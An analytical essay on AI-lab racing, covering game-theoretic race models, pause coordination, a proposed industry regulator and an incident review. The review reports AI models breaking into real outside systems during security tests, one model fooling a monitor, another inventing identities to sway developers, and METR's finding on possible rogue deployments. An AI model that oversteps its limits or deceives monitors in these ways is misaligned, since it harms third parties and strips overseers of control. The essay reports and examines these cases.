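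A second laboratory stops the owner of the first from deciding alone how people will use AGI. It can also check the first one's work. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), Musk suggested in July 2026 that AI companies review one another's models before release. Competitors have the skill to find flaws and a commercial reason to look for them. But they also have a reason to exaggerate what they find and copy what they see, so someone neutral would need to oversee the reviews.

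A company that is far ahead can spend months on testing and still finish first, but each new competitor shortens that time. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues that a monopoly run by a responsible developer is preferable to breakneck competition, because it gives society time to understand and regulate the technology. This argument depends heavily on the developer being responsible, and Musk complained that Page was not.

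OpenAI recognized this danger even though it began as a counterweight to Google. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the company expresses concern about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the case against extra competitors as a short mathematical model. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level.

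A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, but how much safety it can maintain and still win has to be worked out. Armstrong and colleagues give the answer but omit the algebra, which takes only a few steps. Suppose the leader is ahead by d and chooses safety level s.

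1. To overtake the leader, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − d.
2. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − d, and success is worth 1, so overtaking is worth about s − d.
3. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team.
4. Overtaking therefore pays only if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

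The leader can therefore raise its safety to d/e, its lead divided by the enmity, before the second team has a reason to overtake it. If d/e is more than 1, the leader can choose complete safety.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5. The second team would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to win, and holding back is also worth 0.2 to it (0.5 × 0.4), so it gains nothing by overtaking. If a third team enters halfway between the two, the lead falls to 0.15 and the leader's safety to 0.25. The chance of disaster then rises from 50% to 75%, even if the newcomer doesn't win and its founders only wanted to make AI safer.

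The paper also averages over races in which each team's capability is random. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the paper's formula gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. Extra teams can reduce the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

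A newcomer can also avoid doing harm by caring less about winning. The paper gives every team the same enmity, but the steps above can be applied to each rival separately. If the third team's enmity were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the leader could still keep a safety level of 0.5. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful project that gets close to AGI first is in effect a promise of low enmity.

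People who start a laboratory because they distrust another one are unlikely to be relaxed about losing to it. OpenAI and Anthropic had one chance to reverse their split, when they discussed a merger during Sam Altman's brief removal in 2023. Musk's lawsuit confirmed those talks, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams, but the talks came to nothing.

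Shared ownership can also reduce enmity, and Google's large stake in Anthropic may do so. A windfall clause, a promise to share extreme profits, could have a similar effect across the industry. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies this idea using the same race model.

### A careless leader

Every team in the model fears disaster equally, so a team with no rivals would be perfectly safe. This leaves out Musk's worry about Page. Suppose instead that the leading company's owner thinks the danger is exaggerated and will choose a safety level of 0.2 however far ahead the company is. A careful competitor that stays behind changes this only if it persuades the owner to reconsider. To make the outcome safer by winning, it needs a large advantage in capability. With an advantage of 0.15, it could use a safety level of almost 0.35 and still finish first, but with no advantage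 it would have to be less careful than the other company, with a safety level below 0.2.

This is a better argument for leading than the one OpenAI and Anthropic usually give, which is that leaders have more influence. But it is also harder to satisfy, because being more careful than Google isn't enough if a company has to give up its caution to get ahead.

### What later models change

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and only at the end of the race. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows for an accident at any one laboratory that ruins them all. In its model, safety research also has more time to catch up when development slows.

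Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. He starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies take 18 months to get through this period and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
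| Two companies race | 53% |
| Three companies race | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 81% |
| One of three almost stops its capability research | 57% |
| A common rule makes all three almost stop | 6% |

In the model, a fourth company adds much less risk than a third. With four companies, each already puts the maximum allowed compute into research, so a fifth adds no more risk. A late entrant such as xAI might therefore have done less harm than an earlier one, though it also had less of a monopoly to break.

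Gan chose these inputs to illustrate a scenario and didn't estimate them from real companies. If the three-company race carries a 25% risk instead, the common rule helps much less, cutting the risk to about 4%. The percentages are less trustworthy than his conclusion that one company's restraint achieves far less than a common rule.

Gan's result on openness partly supports the nonprofit that Musk wanted in 2015, which was supposed to publish its work. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. But this requires every laboratory to take part, because one that publishes while Google keeps its findings private just helps Google. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, who could read the published findings too.

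The models differ on whether companies should know how well their rivals are doing. With two teams and the same settings as before, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 50% chance of disaster when neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and 67% when both teams know both capabilities. But the teams in this model choose a safety level once and can't react to each other.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can watch each other and stop racing. If the risk is high enough and each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may keep going until a disaster happens. In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms slow down and speed up again, and find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for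 a while.

So the kind of information matters. A company has a reason to take more risks if it learns that its rival is close behind, but it can stop too without losing ground if it learns that its rival has stopped.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested part of this on people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers concluded that early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind led to unsafe choices, and that appetite for risk alone didn't explain them. However, each participant's risk affected only that participant, so the experiment can't show how people behave when an accident would hurt everyone.

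### What happened when rivals caught up

OpenAI, which Musk co-founded as a counterweight to Google, achieved its first aim. No single company controls frontier AI in 2026, and the lead changes every few months. OpenAI deserves only part of the credit or blame, because some competition would have come anyway. Facebook and Baidu were bidding for researchers before OpenAI was founded, and Google later published the transformer for anyone to use.

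But the argument for a counterweight can be repeated indefinitely. It helped to produce OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and anyone who distrusts those three and Google can use it to justify starting a fifth laboratory.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic because he thought it was more cautious, which was supposed to be the justification for Anthropic's existence. He quit in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). He is only one employee, but he has worked at both companies.

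ChatGPT is the clearest example of a rival making a leader less cautious. Google announced its own chatbot about two months after its head of AI had defended moving slowly.

Three years later, Google put pressure on OpenAI. Its Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models in November 2025, and in early December Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He told them to focus on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later, though it said the model had been in development for months.

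OpenAI's code red is weaker evidence of danger than Google's. The projects OpenAI postponed were commercial products, and no public evidence shows that it skipped safety tests to release GPT-5.2. But the code red does show how quickly a company will rearrange its work when its lead disappears, and people who are told to hurry are less likely to ask for another month of testing.

Anthropic's current safety policy follows nearly the same logic as the race model, in which the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. The policy's promises to delay development don't apply when a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind.

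### What rivals copied

Companies have also copied one another's precautions, as Anthropic's "race to the top" predicts. In the fastest example, Altman promised on 12 September 2026 to match Anthropic's offer to outside evaluators, just hours after Dario Amodei announced it, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026). OpenAI had its first agreements with evaluators by mid-November. Musk and Demis Hassabis also praised the essay in which Amodei made the offer, but neither is reported to have matched it.

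Competition probably wasn't the only reason. Both companies were under pressure after the Hugging Face break-in, and Coxon had just resigned. Letting evaluators in also takes a company little time, so it was one of the easier precautions to copy.

A more demanding precaution, holding back models that are good at hacking, may also have spread. After Anthropic restricted Mythos, OpenAI sold a cybersecurity model only to approved firms and Google gave vetted security partners early access to Gemini 4 Argon. But according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split access into tiers. Government pressure may therefore explain some of what looks like imitation.

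Companies also copy looser rules, such as the clauses in their safety frameworks that take rivals' weaker safeguards into account. Competition has spread precautions that delay companies by days or weeks, but there is no good example of it spreading one that made a company lose its place in the race.

### Each would pause if the others did

The leaders of these companies say they would accept a slower race. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause. "I think so", he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh introduce their analysis with this exchange.

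In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. That month, Altman said developers might need to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up. In September, he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", which is less definite than what Hassabis said at Davos.

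In his September essay, Amodei asks companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to have outside evaluators confirm it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Amodei doesn't want to stop all training. Sharma reports that he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially.

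A made-up example shows why sincere offers like these may still not lead to a pause. Two companies each expect a payoff of 10 if both pause and 6 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 3 and the other gets 9. Each company would pause if it were sure the other would, since 10 is better than 9. But if it expects the other to race, it will race too, because 6 is better than 3. Pausing has the higher expected payoff only if a company is more than 75% sure that its rival will pause.

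More competitors make that confidence harder to reach. If a company has three rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all three do is 73%. If one defector is enough to end the pause, the company should keep racing even though it trusts each rival individually. This may be the most important drawback of adding a careful competitor, because the newcomer makes an agreement harder even if its own promises are reliable.

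If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 9, no amount of trust would help, because each company would do better by breaking the agreement. Outsiders can't easily tell which situation the companies are in. An executive who would secretly keep racing can still offer to pause if everyone else does, since the company doesn't have to do anything until everyone else agrees.

Pausing second is also safer for a company than pausing first, because waiting for proof that its rival has stopped avoids the risk of pausing alone. But if every company waits, none of them stops. The outside evaluators now at Anthropic and OpenAI could shorten the wait if they were allowed to tell each company what the other was doing. This still wouldn't cover competitors that haven't given anyone similar access.

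Competition from China makes a long pause harder. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, so if American companies paused together for two or three months, they would lose part of their lead, and a year's pause could erase it. The gap might close more slowly if Chinese developers depend on American models, because they would have less to learn from if American companies stopped releasing new ones. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that many people suspected Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

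American competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges joint work on standards case by case, so an agreement on safety might be legal even though one on prices wouldn't be. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

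Anthropic's pause on 30 November was a partial first move. In Gan's scenario, one company that almost stops its research achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. Anthropic hasn't gone nearly that far, and it can continue research on models it doesn't release.

### A referee for the industry

In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body that would eventually make every company wait up to 30 days before a release, so none would fall behind the others by waiting. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he models the body on FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers in the United States.

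The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Its reviews would be voluntary at first. They could cover foreign and open-weight models but would exempt smaller developers' ordinary models. The body would look for dangerous abilities and signs of deception, and would eventually write its own secret tests so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them.

Musk called the plan "a good starting point for discussions", and Altman called it "thoughtful", Kahn reports. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it.

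The body would have a heavy workload. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 models in the six weeks to 18 November. If all 12 had qualified for a 30-day review, the body would have been reviewing about eight at any time.

A more serious weakness is that the reviews take place just before release. While the body was still testing a finished model, the company could use that model for its own research and train the next one. Hassabis says the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development "if deemed necessary", but does not say who would decide that or how anyone would check compliance. To give companies the confidence to stop together, the body would need to see what each was training and report violations quickly.

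FINRA's record is discouraging. A former head of enforcement at FINRA said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to restrict high-risk brokerages, it restricted none, although SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that qualified. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it isn't neutral, but it based its count on public records. An AI body could be under even more pressure, because it might get most of its money from five or six companies, whereas FINRA oversees thousands of firms and can risk angering one of them.

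Amodei prefers a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such an agency wouldn't rely on companies to submit their models voluntarily. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, sees the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but wants a clear plan for making them mandatory. Neither approach could control a model that a foreign government built for its own military, because that government wouldn't need permission to sell it in America.

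Hassabis's plan is probably still worth trying, because it would give companies practice in submitting to the same tests and wouldn't prevent Congress from creating a stronger agency later. The plan would do much more to stop unsafe releases than to slow the race.

The Trump administration considered creating such a body in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the order went no further at the time. In September the White House instead persuaded six companies to sign its voluntary accord, which President Trump called "morally binding".

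Under the accord, each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Gan points out that the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI or require them to publish their audits. The accord may therefore not help a company find out whether its rivals have slowed down.

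## What the companies' incidents show about risk

Safety grades and written commitments are indirect evidence of risk. If some strategies are safer than others, the difference should eventually show in the harm that companies' products do. So far the difference is clear in what their chatbots produce, less clear in how the chatbots treat private data and vulnerable users, and barely visible in whether companies can keep their models under control. Anthropic has a much better safety grade than Meta, yet in 2026 both admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' systems.

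### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in replies to X users, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked a Jewish-sounding surname to hatred of white people. xAI deleted posts, temporarily switched off Grok's text replies and apologized four days later. It said a software update had put old instructions back into Grok's prompt for 16 hours. They were instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI removed them. Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report the company to the European Commission, and a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan.

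According to xAI, the posts came partly from instructions to show less restraint, which fits Musk's complaint that rival models were too politically correct. But the instruction to match users' tone probably did as much harm. A model that copies an extremist's tone will sound like an extremist, even if its developer has trained it to seek the truth. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please", a fault similar to that of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

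Heavier tuning can go wrong too. In February 2024, Gemini's image generator, which Google had tuned to show a range of ethnicities, drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War. The images were embarrassing but threatened nobody, and Google stopped the generator from drawing people for about six months.

### Millions of sexualized images

At the end of 2025, X users discovered that they could reply to a stranger's photograph and have Grok undress the person in it. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post cites an estimate of about 3 million sexualized images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Both numbers are estimates that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, scaled up from a sample,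 so 23,000 is not a firm minimum.

Another group, AI Forensics, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and that 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. The ages were estimated using Google's Gemini model, and the 2% may include some 18-year-olds, so this isn't a count of children either. There is little doubt that the total is large, though the exact number is uncertain.

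Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images. His statement covered only part of what regulators were asking about, since a sexualized picture of a child in underwear can also be illegal. In January xAI said it had blocked requests for sexualized images of real people. Reuters found in February that Grok still made such images, even after users warned that the people in them had not consented, and NBC News found more in April.

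Reuters also gave identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. This comparison is the best evidence that xAI's choices mattered, because it tests the companies on the same task. The rivals had the technology to make the images but had trained their models not to.

Former employees describe how xAI came to be different. They told the Washington Post that Musk pushed for a new measure of success, "user active seconds", according to a summary in HuffPost Greece's *Η xAI εκπαίδευσε το Grok του Μασκ με υλικό σεξουαλικής βίας*. The company then loosened its filters on sexual content and launched sexualized AI characters, despite internal warnings about the legal risks. Liberal.gr's *xAI*, which summarizes reports from The Verge and TechCrunch, cites another former employee who said Musk was trying to make Grok more "unhinged" because he saw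 safety as a kind of censorship. Former employees may exaggerate a company's faults, but these accounts fit the product xAI released and the "Spicy" mode that SpaceX later warned investors about.

The way Grok's pictures spread added to the harm done by weak filters. Users needed no skill to make the pictures, and Grok posted them publicly on X, often directly under the victim's own photograph, so spreading them took no effort. The same model in a separate app would have made many of the same pictures, but fewer people would have seen them. xAI combined a permissive image generator with a social network and a target for keeping users active, and each made the others more harmful.

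Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, but investigations in Britain and the European Union have taken much longer. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a case on 12 January into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks to its users, including children. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in October. The case entered its decision phase that month, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). British law also covers pictures that a standalone chatbot makes for one user less well than pictures that people share on X.

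The European Commission's case was open in December too. Vergnolle points out that X never assessed Grok in the risk reports that EU law requires for its service. The EU has since banned AI systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect in early December, and the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were protecting users, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced the ones it had.

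### Private code and exposed documents

xAI has had privacy failures as well, but they are harder to blame on its strategy. In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, was copying users' entire projects to the company's storage. The copies included a planted file that Grok had been told not to read, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Elon Musk's xAI is facing backlash*. In one test, the tool stored nearly 27,800 times as much data as the model needed for the task, and turning off the "Improve the model" setting didn't stop the copying. xAI replied that it never keeps code from business customers who have a zero-retention agreement. A company trying to catch up in coding has an obvious use for real code, though that doesn't establish why xAI collected it.

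The second case looks like an accident. Anyone could find apps that people had built with Grok Build, and these exposed information from a hospital group, a fire department and xAI itself. Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* reports that the company didn't respond until researchers tagged Musk on X. It then took down 24 of its own apps but left customers' apps open.

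xAI's rivals have had leaks too. In 2025, for example, conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share appeared in Google searches. Nobody has run the same privacy test on all the companies, so the evidence at most suggests that xAI is worse. xAI's slow response reflects worse on the company than the flaw does, because it could have chosen to act faster.

### Lawsuits over users' suicides

The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, Google and other companies, in which families allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm.

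Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT drew him away from his family and that OpenAI designed it to make users dependent, by giving it a memory of past conversations and a warm, agreeable manner. They also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety tests of GPT-4o to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies causing his death. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. The company has since added parental controls, and admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

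The first suits against Google concerned Character.AI, the start-up from which it had hired Noam Shazeer. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died in 2024 after months of talking to one of the app's characters, sued both companies. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, though settling doesn't establish that either was at fault. Two months later, a father sued Google over his adult son's use of Google's own Gemini.

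The families argue that companies build chatbots that are hard to leave because they earn more when people keep talking. OpenAI has said it doesn't measure success by time spent, but The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users had been more likely to come back to the flattering version of GPT-4o, and that this helped persuade the company to release it. OpenAI had no advertising then, but a subscription business also needs people to return, so companies that don't sell ads can face the same temptation.

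Researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks in 2025 and found that those who used ChatGPT most each day reported more loneliness and more dependence on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

The number of lawsuits can't settle the question either. Roughly 700,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, or about one in 11,000. ChatGPT has nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, so at the average rate about 100,000 of them would die by suicide every year even if it had no effect on anyone. Some of them would have discussed suicide with the chatbot. But if ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by just 1%, that would mean about 1,000 more or fewer deaths a year, and nobody would notice the change in the totals.

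The claim that design choices encourage dependence is therefore plausible but only moderately supported. Judging whether those choices have caused particular deaths requires the records of individual conversations, which courts are better able to examine than outside researchers.

### Break-ins during security tests

Before releasing a model, companies test how well it can hack. They often give it a fictional target inside a closed network and remove some of the usual safeguards to see what the model can do. Anthropic, Google and Meta all used the contractor Irregular for some of these tests. In one of Irregular's scenarios, the fictional company shared its name with a real website, and a mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet. In a few runs, models searched for the target online and broke into real systems.

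Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and published the results a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two victims it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had been told they had no internet access.

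Anthropic changed its mind in September. By then it had found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, and had gone through about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. It concluded that its models had dismissed good evidence that their surroundings were real and had behaved recklessly to finish the task. In the worst case, harmful code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the original incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated.

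Meta confirmed on 5 August that a Muse Spark model had broken into another company, after The Information reported it. Meta blamed Irregular's configuration and promised a full account once it had the facts, according to Gold (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.

Google took longer to disclose its incidents. Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, and Irregular says it told the affected laboratories in late July. Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). It had contacted the three companies. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended and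 Gemini had stopped by itself.

Gemini's restraint is less reassuring than it sounds. One of Anthropic's models also stopped when it recognized that its target was real, but it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same test. Without a similar experiment on Gemini, nobody can tell whether it would reliably stop in the same situation.

These incidents are hard to trace to advertising, founder control or a leader's views on extinction. Haste may have contributed, since Irregular says it usually has only 48 to 72 hours to run its tests. Companies that release models every few weeks need quick results, whatever their strategy.

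*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, argues that the later disclosures describe the same underlying fault and are "not materially separate incidents". Irregular has an interest in saying so, and a critic told The Record that no outsider could check its account. But it is largely right about containment, because three companies using one faulty supplier are much weaker evidence of a general weakness than three companies making separate mistakes. OpenAI's case counts separately because its models found their own way out of a closed environment.

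There is also independent evidence that alignment is unreliable. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried unsuccessfully to influence real software developers, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). The agents had not escaped containment, so stronger containment would not have solved the problem.

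METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR thought the agents were far from able to keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

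Together, these findings are strong evidence that no leading company can yet rely on its models to stay within their instructions. They are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary users are at risk, because in most of the tests the model was either told to attack something or given unusual freedom.

### Why incident counts can't rank the companies

Anthropic has disclosed four break-ins from Irregular's tests, Google three and Meta one. These counts are not evidence that Meta's models are the safest. The table uses invented numbers to show how a better company can still have a worse record.

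| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| How often its model oversteps | 1 run in 10,000 | 1 run in 2,000 |
| Test runs | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Incidents that happen | 20 | 5 |
| Share of runs it reviews | 100% | 40% |
| Incidents it finds | 20 | 2 |
| Incidents it publishes | 20 | 1 |

If Company A's model is five times safer than Company B's, but the public hears of 20 incidents at A and one at B, a reader who trusted the count would choose the less safe company. B would also learn that it benefits from not looking for incidents.

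METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that came from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI don't appear among the public cases, and METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse ones. Google's count of break-ins might likewise still be zero if The Wall Street Journal had not found out about Gemini. xAI's disclosed count is zero, which could mean that its models behaved well, that it ran fewer tests or that it never searched the results.

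Differences in how people use the chatbots also distort incident counts. Grok's worst output appeared in public, where researchers could collect thousands of examples, while most conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini are private. ChatGPT's huge number of users also makes it more likely to be involved in a lawsuit than a chatbot with few users, regardless of which is safer.

Safety grades can't correct for this either, because they partly depend on the same incidents. The Future of Life Institute added an indicator for major safety incidents to its 2026 index, so xAI's F for current harms isn't independent proof that badly graded companies do more damage. The index's evidence also dates from before the break-ins were disclosed.

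A fairer comparison would give every company's model the same tasks, search all the results equally hard and publish everything. Reuters came close with its image requests. METR is best placed to make such a comparison for loss of control because it has worked inside several of the companies, but those companies still decide how much it may reveal. Two of the cases in its catalogue came from companies it doesn't name.
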